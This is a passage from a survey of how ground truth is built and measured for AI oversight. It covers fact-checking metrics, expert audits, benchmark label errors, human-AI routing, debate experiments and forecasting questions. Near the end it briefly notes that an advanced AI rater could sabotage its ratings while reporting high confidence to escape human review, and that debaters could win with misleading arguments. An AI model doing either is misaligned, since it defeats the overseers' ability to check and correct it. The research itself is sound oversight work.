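| Clara Voss designed the harbour lighthouse in Eldmouth. | A museum page names someone else. | Refuted |
| About 40,000 vehicles cross the Alder Bridge every day. | A council page gives 40,000 for 2009 and 28,000 for 2025. | Refuted |
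| The Alder Bridge survived the flood of 1938 undamaged. | No page mentions the bridge's condition after the flood. | Not enough information |
| Steel is an alloy of iron and carbon. | An encyclopedia confirms it. | Supported |

Search engines display a few lines from each page, called a snippet. For the traffic claim, the snippet might contain only the figure of 40,000, and a checker that read no further would wrongly label the claim "supported".

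To turn the labels into a score, let $T$ be the number of claims and $S$ the number of supported ones. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, give the usual formulas:

$$P = \frac{S}{T}, \qquad R_K = \min\left(1, \frac{S}{K}\right)$$

$P$ is precision, the share of claims that are supported. $R_K$ is recall, and $K$ is the number of supported claims that the experimenter considers enough for a full answer. The score, F1@K, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. If $K$ is 5, the bridge answer has a precision of 3/6, a recall of 3/5 and an F1@K of about 0.55. A checker misled by the snippet would report a precision of 4/6.

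Recall in this sense measures only the number of supported claims. Nobody has a list of everything a good answer about the bridge would contain, so an answer with five supported claims gets full recall even if it leaves out the most important fact. Padding can also raise precision. Without the sentence about steel, the precision of the bridge answer falls from 0.5 to 0.4. When Amatya and colleagues removed irrelevant claims from real answers, precision fell by 4 to 15 percentage points for all the models that answered at length. In their comparison of five ways of training models to be more factual, the choices of evidence source, $K$ and judging model each changed the scores more than any of the training methods did.

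### FActScore and SAFE

The approach became standard after *FActScore* (Min, Krishna et al., 2023) applied it to biographies. The score is the share of an answer's claims that the source supports, averaged over the questions the model did not decline to answer. It rests on three assumptions: nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim, all claims matter equally, and the source does not contradict itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because the pair comes fairly close to meeting all three.

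Paid annotators checked biographies that three AI systems had written of 183 people, at about $4 per biography. Wikipedia supported 58% of ChatGPT's claims, and this share fell from 80% to 16% as the people became more obscure. Where two annotators checked the same biographies, they agreed on 88% to 96% of the claims, depending on the system.

Min and colleagues deliberately measured whether Wikipedia supported each claim, because sources often conflict and readers trust different ones. To see what "unsupported" meant in practice, they re-examined 30 claims with that label, all from a system that could search the web. Ten contradicted a sentence in Wikipedia by a word or a number, for example by calling a baseball player pitcher of the year when he had been pitcher of the week. For another seven, the annotator had to read the whole page to find the problem, which was often that the page didn't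 mention something it should have if the claim were true. Annotators had mislabeled three of the 30.

Min and colleagues also built an automatic version, which estimated a system's overall score with an error of less than 2%. That is accurate enough to compare systems, but individual labels can be wrong much more often, because errors in opposite directions cancel out in an average. Oversight experiments need the individual labels, which Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* on 786 claims from biographies. Three people had checked each claim using the whole internet, and the automatic FActScore agreed with the majority of them on only 70% of the claims. Much of the disagreement arose because FActScore checked claims against a narrow source. For example, it rejected a true claim about who directed a film because it looked only at the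 page of an actor in the film.

In 2024, Jerry Wei and colleagues replaced Wikipedia with Google Search in a checker called SAFE. It rewrites each claim to make sense on its own, discards irrelevant claims, runs up to five searches for each remaining claim, and gives a verdict based on the search snippets. In the test by Zhao and colleagues, SAFE agreed with the human majority on 84.5% of the claims. Checking an answer cost about $0.49 and took nearly half an hour when SAFE handled the claims one at a time.

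Zhao and colleagues attribute many of SAFE's errors to the search snippets, which often lacked the context needed to interpret them. Running more searches mostly returned the same results or added irrelevant ones. Their own checker first reads a Wikipedia page and runs a single search only if the page does not support the claim. It reached 89.3% agreement for about $0.07 per answer, although Wikipedia is unusually good on biographies.

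They also removed SAFE's relevance check because they had seen no completely irrelevant claims in the answers they studied. But Amatya and colleagues found irrelevant claims in 36% of the biographies from one model. The difference may be because that model was trained with a reward that counted any supported claim, relevant or not.

### Checkers that search again where it matters

Newer checkers try to handle related claims together. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *EAVer*, trained a small language model to group claims about the same person or event. If the model is confident about every claim in a group, it judges them from memory. Otherwise it runs a search for the group, writes a short note on the results, and uses the note to judge the related claims. EAVer needed about three searches per answer, compared with 107 for SAFE.

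On a set of human-labelled answers, Zheng and colleagues measured a macro-F1 of 74% for EAVer and 62% for SAFE. EAVer still accepted 36% of the unsupported claims, and SAFE accepted 66%. Claude Opus 4.8, a much larger model, scored 72% without searching. On another set, EAVer was right about 85% of the claims on which it had high confidence and 80% of those on which it had low confidence, but only 67% of those in between. Zheng and colleagues suggest that medium-confidence claims are familiar enough to prompt vague searches. For example, a search on whether Einstein won the Nobel Prize in 1922 finds pages that mention both the 1921 prize and its presentation in 1922, which the checker can easily confuse.

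Splitting an answer into claims can introduce errors, for example by dropping a qualification or changing the meaning of a phrase. *ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) therefore keeps sentences whole where possible. Its checker draws a graph of each sentence, with points for people, places and other entities and lines for the factual links between them. If all the points are connected and no two are more than three steps apart, the checker judges the whole sentence at once. Otherwise it judges each link separately. If the evidence leaves some links undecided, the checker writes a new claim about just those links and searches again.

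The second search made a large difference. In a version that applied the same checks to every sentence, regardless of its graph, a small OpenAI model with ten search results per sentence caught only 16% of the unsupported sentences. Giving it 20 results lowered the figure to 11%, and longer extracts from the pages lowered it to 9%. With ten results and a second search on the undecided parts, it caught 52%, while the share of supported sentences that it recognised fell from 95% to 89%. Searching for the part of the claim that was still in doubt helped here, whereas more text alone is apparently not enough to fix misleading snippets.

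Neither checker is accurate enough to provide ground truth on its own. Across three test sets, ElementCheck's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on supported and on unsupported sentences) was 65% to 70%, depending on the underlying model, compared with 50% for guessing.

### When specialists supply the truth

The natural alternative is to ask experts. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tested how well experts check research reports that AI agents write after searching the scientific literature. A report may contain hundreds of claims, and a difficult claim can take hours to check.

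The specialists were PhD students in fields such as public health and control theory, each with at least one peer-reviewed paper as first author in the area they were checking. They wrote research questions in their specialities, received reports on those questions from three AI systems, and chose the reports they felt most confident checking. The researchers then selected about 40 sentences per report, favouring important claims and likely errors, and the specialists labelled them.

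About a quarter of the sentences were hidden tests to which the researchers knew the answer. They made the false claims by altering genuine sentences from reports. One alteration swapped two papers, so that each was credited with the other's finding. Another changed "about one per 1,000" bacterial cells to one in every 300. A third called persistence the primary factor linked to listening scores, when the study had found it was one of several. A sentence counted as unsupported if any part of it was, so the researchers only had to confirm that their change had introduced an error, which did not require expertise in the subject.

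True claims needed more care, so the researchers picked narrow claims with a citation, such as a single statistic. They used a language model to check that the cited source supported each claim, then checked again themselves. The specialists were later shown how all the test claims had been made, and they agreed with 99.3% of the answers.

Working alone, the specialists judged 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly, even though they reported high confidence and had to pass the test to receive full pay. Rejecting every claim would have scored 84%, because 120 of the 143 were false. The specialists made 56 mistakes. Only 23 claims were true, so in at least 33 of those mistakes they accepted a false claim. They were probably more accurate on ordinary claims, because only 27% of those turned out to be unsupported.

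### Auditing evidence from AI challengers

Huang and colleagues then used the specialists as auditors of AI checkers in a procedure that they call *audit-then-score*. It works as follows:

1. The specialists' own labels, with reasons where available, become the first version of the benchmark.
2. An AI checker, the challenger, judges every claim. Where it disagrees with the current label, it submits its own verdict and evidence.
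3. The specialist compares the two cases and changes the label only if the challenger's evidence or reasoning is stronger.
4. The changes produce a new version of the benchmark, and the researchers score the challenger against that version.

Three audit rounds followed the unaided round, each with a stronger challenger. The specialists' accuracy on the hidden claims rose from 60.8% to 80.4%, then to about 86%, then to 90.9%. They knew that both human and AI labels contained errors, but not how good the challengers were.

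The published percentages make it possible to work out what happened to each of the 143 hidden claims in the first audit.

| Specialist before the audit | Challenger | Number of claims | Specialist right afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 40 | 32 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 16 | 0 |
| Right | Right | 64 | 64 |
| Right | Wrong | 23 | 19 |

The challenger was right about 73% of the claims, so the specialists' final judgements were more accurate than both the challenger's and their own earlier ones. The specialists accepted most of the challenger's good corrections and rejected most of its bad ones, but they did not correct any claim that both sides had got wrong.

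It is less clear how much of the rise was due to the AI evidence, because the specialists were also looking at the same claims again, and no comparison group did so without AI. The audits took less effort than the initial work. The whole benchmark took more than 400 hours of expert and in-house time, and the three audit rounds on the test set accounted for about a third of the specialists' effort on that set.

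The larger risk is that the labels drift towards whatever the challengers can argue. A label changes only when a challenger disputes it, and the challenger wins by finding and explaining better evidence. A true claim could therefore be labelled false if the evidence for it is obscure and many accessible sources contradict it. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that repeated updates could tune the benchmark to the challengers' reasoning style and search habits, and they plan to leave most future audits to AI systems. Their safeguards are to keep testing accuracy on the hidden claims and to bring the specialists back once updates have changed more than 5% of the labels.

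These safeguards would catch a general decline in quality but might miss a subtle drift. Drift would be most likely on questions where the literature is divided, and the hidden claims include few of these because they consist of inserted errors and narrow, well-cited facts.

The benchmark also favours the researchers' own checker, which reads whole documents and asks follow-up questions about them, because versions of it were the challenger in two of the three audits and so helped determine the labels. It scored 83.4%, compared with 55.9% for SAFE. The checker had no part in labelling SciFact, an older set of scientific claims, and its verdicts matched 84.6% of the labels there. Huang and colleagues examined the 29 disagreements and found that in 12 of them the evidence supplied with SciFact did not justify the label. They estimated the checker's real accuracy at 94.7%, but this estimate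 leaves out any errors that the checker shared with SciFact.

### What a carefully controlled label costs

DeepFact's labels can change over time, but in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) fixed the date and the permitted sources before anyone checked a claim. Their benchmark, JSFactCheckBench, contains 1,913 claims from AI answers to 85 questions about misleading information on Japanese social media. Each label records whether the claim was true on the day the researchers collected the evidence, because the answers to 46% of the questions could change over time. The evidence had to come from a list of 1,397 web domains, including those of government, universities, newspapers and listed companies. The researchers excluded two fact-checking sites because their articles might reveal the verdict.

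Three professional annotators checked every claim, for a total of about $7.50 per claim. They found support for 49% of the claims and evidence against 13%. Another 9%, such as opinions, were impossible to evaluate. The annotators didn't have enough information to judge the remaining 29%, although they almost always had pages to read. Niwa and colleagues let one annotator who found evidence overrule two who found none, so for nearly all of this 29%, none of the three had found evidence.

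This merging rule is reasonable because a relevant passage is easier to miss than to find, but it allows one person's misreading to decide a label. As a check, two more people relabelled 50 of the claims, and all the labels matched on 94% of them. They received the passage that the first annotators had used, so the check covered how the annotators read the evidence, not whether they had missed better evidence.

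The annotators also recorded how much each claim mattered to the question. Asked whether calling an ambulance in Japan is free, a model might answer that it is and add that the hospital may charge for treatment. The first claim is the main one because it answers the question, and the second is supplementary. Niwa and colleagues gave six language models the web page behind each label, and all six judged main claims less accurately than supplementary ones. The differences ranged from 4 to 12 percentage points and were statistically significant for three models. The overall scores partly hid this problem because there were about two and a half times as many supplementary claims as main ones. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest overall accuracy, at 75%, but judged only 67% of the main claims correctly.

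Restoring context by showing the models the original question and full answer along with the claim made the four smaller models much less accurate. One of them labelled 54% of the claims "supported" when it saw only the claim, its date and the decisive passage, but 93% when it also saw the question and answer, despite an instruction not to treat the answer as evidence. A checker that rewrites each claim to stand alone may therefore be safer than one that reads it within the full answer, as long as the rewriting is accurate.

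### Errors in existing benchmarks

Many researchers avoid these costs by using ready-made benchmarks, but they inherit the benchmarks' mistakes. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) examined 1,749 items from 14 fact-checking datasets, in which the task is to decide whether a document supports a statement. They had already removed statements that nobody could check, such as ones with an unexplained "this". Four language models judged the items. Where a model disagreed with the official label and three AI judges approved its reasoning, people reviewed the case.

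Human reviewers found that 117 labels (6.7%) were wrong and another 159 items (9.1%) were ambiguous. In one ambiguous case, a statement about the "Red Devils" was supported only if the reader knew the nickname refers to Manchester United. Other items were ambiguous because of rounding, or because a document gave only part of a person's name. The true number of faulty items is probably higher, because people reviewed only the 344 items that the models had flagged.

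A few per cent of wrong labels can matter when the systems being compared have similar scores, as the earlier formula for label noise implies. Seo and colleagues corrected the labels, removed the ambiguous items and ranked nine checkers again. MiniCheck, a small specialised model, fell from second place to fifth, behind three larger models that it had seemed to beat.

Errors of this kind also occur in recent datasets with careful annotators. For *NewsBench* (2026), a fact-checker reviewed more than 200 claims from AI-written news that experts had called true and an AI judge had called false. In 60% of the cases, the judge was right or the claim was open to a specific objection. One claim stated that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, but some remained.

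Other disagreements have no clear resolution. The labels in *CommunityFact* (2026), which come from notes that social media users write to correct misleading posts, matched independent judgements on 90.3% of the examples checked. Some of the mismatches were on topics such as the status of Kashmir, where reasonable judges can frame the same facts differently. People also disagree about when to use the label "not enough information". In *TRILOGUE* (2026), a set of spoken dialogues, people who disagreed with that label in English or Kazakh usually chose "true" or "false" instead. Whether someone chooses the label may depend partly on how long they are willing to search.

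### Support at a stated date

Retrieval establishes whether the sources a checker can reach support a claim on a particular date, which usually matches whether the claim is true. For example, SciFact labels as true the claim that ADHD medication does not increase the risk of serious cardiovascular events in young and middle-aged adults. Early research supported this claim, but later studies that followed patients for longer reported a modest increase in cardiovascular disease, and DeepFact's checker rejected the claim based on such evidence. The label was defensible when the dataset appeared and is doubtful now, although the medication's effects have not changed.

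Benchmarks also differ in how they treat a claim that the sources don't mention. FActScore's annotators often took a claim's absence from Wikipedia as a sign that it was false. In JSFactCheckBench, absence from the permitted sources normally means that there is not enough information to judge the claim. But if the claim is that something has not happened, such as that a weather agency has not issued a certain forecast, finding no mention of the event in those sources counts as support. Each rule is sensible for its purpose, but they would give different answers about the bridge that survived the flood.

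The sources can also be wrong. Huang and colleagues note that their checker can only compare claims with the existing literature and cannot run experiments. A published result that nobody could reproduce would still count as support until someone published the failure, and until then an overseer would lose marks for rightly doubting it.

An experimenter can at least make clear which question the overseer was answering by recording the date, permitted sources and supporting passage for each label, and by giving the overseer the same date.

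## How well people with AI help judge factual claims

Experimenters can use labelled claims to measure how often people judge claims correctly, alone and with AI help. In one of the most detailed experiments of this kind, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (*Human-AI Complementarity*, 2025) used 1,918 sentences from chatbot answers. The company's chatbot, then called Bard and now Gemini, gave these answers to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. "Complementarity" means that people and an AI system judge more accurately together than either does alone.

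Three trained fact-checkers labelled each sentence "accurate" or "inaccurate", and the majority label became the ground truth. The researchers dropped every sentence that any of the three thought needed no checking. A typical sentence is the statement that phosphorus and nitrogen act as fertilisers for algae.

The human overseers were 475 people from Prolific, a website for paid online studies, who could search the web. The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained on human demonstrations to check claims by retrieving evidence. It quoted its evidence word for word and explained its reasoning before giving a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted runs and took the majority verdict.

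The AI rater was right on 87.7% of the sentences, and individual people on 75.1%. Taking the majority vote of the five or six people who judged each sentence raised human accuracy to 80.6%. (An appendix to the paper gives 84.7% for the same vote, which is still below the AI rater.)

### Sending uncertain sentences to people

The AI rater was better overall, but people did better on the sentences where it was least confident. Jain and colleagues measured its confidence in a verdict as the share of its runs that agreed with that verdict, which ranged from 0.5 to 1. They accepted the AI's verdict if its confidence was above 0.62 and otherwise used the people's majority vote. Under this rule, called confidence-based routing, people judged 280 sentences, or about 15% of the set. On those sentences, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI rater was right 60.5% of the time.

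Let $s$ be the share of sentences that go to people, and let $h$ and $a$ be the accuracy of people and of the AI rater on those sentences. Then

$$A_{\text{combined}} = A_{\text{AI}} + s\,(h - a)$$

With these numbers, the gain is 280/1,918 × (71.3 − 60.5), or about 1.6 points, which raises accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%. Even perfect human verdicts on the 280 sentences would have raised accuracy to only about 93.5%, because the AI rater was right on about 92% of the sentences it kept.

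Routing worked here because the AI's confidence predicted its accuracy fairly well, and because people's accuracy fell less than the AI's on the sentences that were difficult for the AI. The gain may be slightly overstated, since the researchers chose the threshold of 0.62 using the same sentences they reported the result on. But routing also beat the AI alone at a range of other thresholds below 0.74.

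The labels also came from people, so any errors that participants shared with the fact-checkers would inflate the participants' accuracy, most likely on difficult sentences. The researchers reviewed some of the labels themselves and found them very accurate.

### Showing evidence but not conclusions

Jain and colleagues next tested whether the AI rater could help people judge the sentences on which its confidence was low. They compared ten conditions, with different people in each. One group worked unaided. Another saw the AI's search results, and a third also saw the quotations it had selected as evidence. Six groups saw various combinations of its evidence and reasoning, its verdict and its confidence. The last group saw two complete AI outputs that argued for opposite verdicts, as in a one-round debate.

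Unaided individuals were right on 67.3% of the 280 sentences, compared with the 71.3% reported earlier for a majority vote. Search results with selected quotations raised individual accuracy to 73.3%, and no other form of help made a statistically significant difference. The debate group scored lowest, at 64.9%, perhaps because its members had twice as much text to read and ignored much of it.

The averages combine large effects in opposite directions. People who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did much better when the verdict was right and much worse when it was wrong. *Over-reliance* means doing worse with help than without it on items the AI gets wrong. It occurred despite an on-screen warning that the AI's output could be misleading, and a bonus for accuracy did not reduce it.

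*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) had found much the same pattern with an older model, GPT-3.5. Eighty people each judged 20 claims about Wikipedia topics. Other people had deliberately written the claims to be hard to check. The judges were right 59% of the time unaided, 73% with ten retrieved Wikipedia paragraphs, and 74% with an explanation from the model that included its verdict. Judging a claim took about one minute with the explanation and two and a half with the paragraphs. But the model's own verdicts were right 78% of the time, so people would have done better by copying them.

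The table shows how accurate people were in the two experiments, depending on whether the AI's verdict was right.

| Experiment | Help shown | Accuracy when AI was right | Accuracy when AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | None | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| | Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| | The same, with reasoning and verdict | 86% | About 45% |
| Si and colleagues | None | 61% | 49% |
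| | Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| | Explanation with verdict | 87% | 35% |
| | Paragraphs and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| | Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |

(The figure of about 45% follows from that group's overall accuracy of 69.8%.)

Participants in Si and colleagues' experiment often said that an explanation looked convincing, especially if it quoted sources, or that they trusted the model because they knew nothing about the topic. Those who rejected a wrong explanation had usually noticed that it contradicted itself. In one case, the model called a claim about a man's death and burial false and then gave facts that supported the claim. Such contradictions will probably become rarer as models improve.

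When people see the AI's evidence but not its verdict, they have to draw the conclusion themselves. The evidence can also help when the AI's conclusion is wrong, because the AI may have found the right page but misunderstood it. According to Jain and colleagues, this matters most after routing, because people then see only the sentences on which the AI's reasoning is least reliable.

The figures in the table suggest when it would be worth showing the verdict. Let $q$ be the AI's accuracy on a batch of sentences, and suppose that the rates measured by Jain and colleagues stay the same whatever $q$ is. The expected accuracy of a person is then

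$$0.64 + 0.153\,q \ \text{ with evidence only,} \qquad 0.45 + 0.41\,q \ \text{ with reasoning and verdict as well}$$

Showing the verdict becomes the better choice when $q$ exceeds about 0.74, but once $q$ exceeds about 0.76, the AI alone is more accurate than a person with either kind of help. On these assumptions, showing a person the verdict is the best option only between those two values. The rates would not really stay constant, but a later result is consistent with this. Jain and colleagues found that varying the kind of help with the AI's confidence was no better than using one kind throughout.

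The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a fact-checking study in which people could consult both explanations and evidence. The explanations did not increase over-reliance, and people often used the evidence to spot persuasive but misleading explanations. People who said they relied more on the AI used the explanations more, while those who said they relied less on it turned to the evidence. Access to sources may therefore protect some people from over-reliance, although adding paragraphs to an explanation gave little protection in the experiment by Si and colleagues.

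### When help stopped helping

Jain and colleagues combined evidence with routing by collecting more verdicts, this time from people who saw search results and quotations. Individuals were right on 75.1% of the 280 sentences, and their majority vote was right on 84.5%. Accuracy on the full set was 91.3% when they used this vote for the sentences that the AI was unsure about, compared with 89.3% when unaided people judged those sentences.

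Some of the extra two points may be due to practice rather than the evidence. Participants gave the unaided verdicts in the first round of the study, when they were new to the task. The evidence round was open to everyone who had taken part before, so many people in it had already practised.

In a later round, unaided individuals were right on 82.7% of the full set, up from 75.1%, and on 74.1% of the 280 difficult sentences, up from 67.3%, possibly because of practice. Showing people evidence no longer helped significantly. Showing them the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, reduced accuracy on the difficult sentences to 70.0%.

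Routing still helped with practised people, giving 90.3% accuracy without AI assistance and 90.5% with evidence. Each sentence received fewer votes in this round, so the difference between these figures and the earlier ones doesn't measure the effect of practice alone. But evidence added only 0.2 points here, which makes it doubtful that it would add two points for experienced checkers. They may gain less because they find the same evidence themselves.

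### Confirmation bias during research

Confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes, can keep people from correcting a mistaken first impression even when they have time and access to sources. An overseer who knows that a model is usually right may start out believing its answer and then research the question in a way that strengthens that belief.

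The larger experiment in *Confirmation bias* tested this with 106 freelancers, who each answered 48 two-option questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an artificial language. They first saw an answer from GPT-4 and learned that such answers were correct "most of the time, but not all of the time". The true rate was 75%. They then researched each question online for about 20 minutes. Half of them also received suggestions from GPT-4 on what to check. For example, for a Lojban translation of "I could do nothing but cry", it suggested looking up whether the verb in each option meant "cry" or "scream".

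The suggestions did not help. Participants who received them were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those who did not. Ten more people who used the web without any AI help also scored 73%, so hours of research with GPT-4's answers gave no visible advantage over research without them. However, scores within this group of ten varied widely. Two people scored higher than all 106 in the main experiment, and two scored 58% or less.

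After their research, people in both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. The researchers suggest that people may have become more confident whenever they confirmed any part of the answer, even though a wrong answer can contain many true statements. Participants who earned $15 for each correct answer showed the same pattern. The suggestions may not have helped because they were poor. Experts judged only about 40% of them likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

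In a smaller experiment, 192 people could question a model but not search the web. Their accuracy was 71%, while the model's was 75%. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This made them more accurate when the model was wrong, as Si and colleagues had found with explanations for both sides, but it did not significantly improve their overall accuracy.

The same researchers offered a less encouraging explanation for the large benefit of AI assistance that Bowman and colleagues had measured in 2022. On the exam questions in that study, participants were less likely to be right if they exchanged more than one message with the assistant. They may have answered the questions they felt sure of and accepted the assistant's answer to the rest. This strategy can be more accurate than either the person or the model alone, even if nobody checks an argument, but its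 advantage shrinks as the model becomes able to correctly answer every question that the person can.

### Debate over contested claims

People may hold firm beliefs about a claim before an AI offers an opinion. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, studied this with 121 claims about COVID-19, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. Experts had already checked the claims against scientific articles. Half of the 68 judges held mainstream views about the disease, and half were sceptical of those views.

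In the debate condition, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides for three rounds, citing sources, and the judge could question both copies. In consultancy, a single copy argued for a side chosen at random. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy left it almost unchanged, from 61.4% to 60.0%.

Mainstream judges ended 15.2 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy. For sceptical judges the difference was 4.7 points and not statistically significant. Both groups improved by about 7 points during debates, but debate's advantage over consultancy was larger for mainstream judges because consultancy made them less accurate. When a consultant argued against a mainstream judge's correct first answer, the judge kept that answer only 39.5% of the time.

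Debate also led to more accurate confidence ratings from the judges than consultancy did. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, which here is the average squared difference between a judge's confidence in an answer and 1 if the answer was right or 0 if it was wrong. Lower is better, and always reporting 50% confidence gives a score of 0.25. The judges scored 0.335 after consultancy and 0.231 after debate, which is only slightly better than always reporting 50%.

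Consultancy is an easy baseline to beat in this experiment because the design made the consultant wrong about half the time. A developer would more often ask a model for the answer it considers correct and then have to decide whether to believe it. *Confirmation bias* reported in 2025 that, to the researchers' knowledge, no published test had shown an oversight method helping human judges more than a modern model that simply argued for its own answer.

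Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used a stronger debater, Claude Opus 4.5, and ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about. One was mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules. The five experiments had 507 participants in total. Each judged one item, and about half began with a false general belief about the topic.

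Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy lowered it from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group started lower, so it had more room to improve, and its final accuracy was still not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Combining several people's verdicts after the debate, with more weight given to confident ones, raised accuracy to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the question among themselves produced no gain beyond that from the debate.

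The judges were also more accurate when they were more confident. Judgements with a reported confidence of at least 85 on a 100-point scale were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% for all judgements, but they made up only 28% of the total. An experimenter could therefore route items by people's confidence as well as the AI's, but this would leave most items undecided.

AI judges benefited less reliably. Without instructions to hold a particular belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. In the COVID-19 experiment, GPT-4o judges instructed to imitate particular people reached 78.5% after debate, compared with 70.1% for human judges. AI judges may therefore be useful, but they may not respond to a debate as people do.

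### What was measured and what a curve would need

None of these experiments shows how oversight changes as the capability gap widens. Most held the AI system fixed and compared different kinds of help. Jain and colleagues did observe two levels of human skill, before and after practice. Unaided individuals went from 12.6 points behind the AI rater to 5.0 points behind, and the benefit of evidence disappeared. But the participants, their experience and the number of votes per sentence all changed between the two observations, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the gap.

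Jain and colleagues also measured the gap between people and the AI rater that helped them, rather than between people and the policy. The policy was an early version of the chatbot, while the AI rater was a newer model with a search tool, so the rater was probably better equipped to check the sentences than the policy was to write them. The results are therefore better evidence about combining two overseers than about overseeing a stronger policy.

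Carro and colleagues used judges that differed in kind as well as strength. They say the gap between judges and debaters was largest for people and small open models. Debate helped people but did not significantly help any of the small models, so the size of the gap alone does not explain the results.

An experiment that traced the curve would have to use increasingly strong policies, vary the strength of the AI helper separately, and keep people's training and the form of help fixed. It would also have to report people's accuracy separately for cases where the helper was right and cases where it was wrong, since average accuracy can rise because the helper makes fewer mistakes, even as people get worse at catching the ones that remain.

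Such an experiment should also vary the difficulty of the questions. *Confirmation bias* points out that a more capable judge may do better in a debate because it already knows the answer, not because it assesses the arguments better. Harder questions would help separate these explanations.

Experiments can also check whether the judge found the real mistake. A judge who rejects a flawed answer for the wrong reason is scored as correct but may miss the next error. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) contains long answers to difficult questions in medicine, science, coding and other subjects, with expert notes on where and why the flawed ones fail. These notes would also help explain any fall in accuracy on harder questions. Judges might be finding the questions more difficult, or debaters might be winning more often with misleading arguments, which is worse because training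 would then reward dishonesty.

### The shrinking human share

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study with Jain as lead author, tested routing with a stronger AI rater. It compared GPT-5-mini with more than 420 people on 1,886 questions from nine sources, covering factual knowledge, long documents and detecting deception. The researchers removed one set of short factual questions from the routing test because the AI was already right on 98.3% of them, while people's majority vote was right on 81.7%.

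On the remaining test questions, the AI was right 68.9% of the time and the people's majority vote was right 49.9% of the time. Routing left about 93% to 99% of these questions with the AI and raised accuracy by only 0.4 points, to 69.3%. A perfect routing rule could have added 8.9 points, because the people were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of these questions. The AI's confidence was too unreliable to identify them. On the deception tasks, it separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

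On questions where the AI was unsure, showing people its two most likely answers with short explanations raised their accuracy by 17.4 points when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong and people most needed help, their accuracy rose by only 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant. People tended to settle on the first suggestion even when the second was correct.

The human share was therefore about 15% in the DeepMind experiment and between 1% and 7% in this one. The tasks, participants and AI models all differed, so the two studies do not establish a trend. The follow-up also had too few questions to measure a gain of 0.4 points reliably, and its participants were not experts. Still, the share would tend to fall as AI improves, unless people improve too, because under the routing formula people should get only the items on which they are likely to be more accurate than the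 AI.

Jain and colleagues call complementarity a "moving target" for this reason. Whenever the AI or the people change, researchers have to find out again which items people judge better, which threshold to use and what help to show. Jain and colleagues argue for repeatable ways of finding this out, since a fixed setup may become useless or harmful, as showing the full AI output did for practised people.

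They give several reasons to keep looking for a human role even if AI raters become better on average. An AI can be excellent at most of a task and unexpectedly poor at part of it. People may also be harder to fool with tricks aimed at an AI rater, and they remain the authority on their own values, though this last point has little bearing on whether a factual sentence is true. Another reason is that an advanced AI rater might deliberately sabotage its ratings. Confidence-based routing would not protect against this, because a dishonest rater could report high confidence and keep the item away from people.

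Better AI raters would also make the experiments harder to run. If a rater is about as good as the experts who supply the labels, researchers can no longer tell from a disagreement which is wrong. Experts already differ in ways that more knowledge may not resolve. In *NewsBench*, most disagreements over factual claims in news were about how strictly to apply the standard, not about the facts. In DeepFact, specialists became much more accurate only when they audited evidence from AI checkers. Jain and colleagues expect researchers will need new ways to collect reliable labels.

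## How forecasting questions supply a late truth

A forecast gets its ground truth from an event, but people or AI systems still have to write the question, wait for the outcome, and rule on what happened. *Resolution* is the event or ruling that settles a forecasting question.

### One question from wording to ruling

In autumn 2025, AI agents at the forecasting company FutureSearch wrote a question on whether the US Treasury's sanctions office would add at least five Venezuela-related people or organisations to its sanctions list, under either of two executive orders, between 15 October and 31 December. It is one of 1,499 questions for testing AI forecasters that Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) produced in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*.

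Each question began with a short text, such as a news article. An agent with web access used the text to generate up to seven loosely worded questions, and a second agent added dates, thresholds and criteria for settling each one. In earlier trials, models without web access had generated questions that made no sense, such as whether a space mission would fly by the end of 2025 when its launch had already moved to 2026.

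Precise wording reduces ambiguity but may not remove it. In the sanctions question, the dates and the number five are clear, but people could disagree about whether "Venezuela-related" includes a Panamanian firm with Venezuelan owners. Unless the criteria cover such a case, whoever resolves the question has to guess what its author meant.

More agents then graded every question on quality, ambiguity and whether an AI agent could settle it. Only questions with the top grade on all three passed. Of 14,073 candidates, 1,499 remained after this step and the removal of duplicates. The set therefore favours questions that AI agents rated as answerable from the web. It also reflects the news of the time, with 121 questions on diplomacy over the war in Gaza and few on science.

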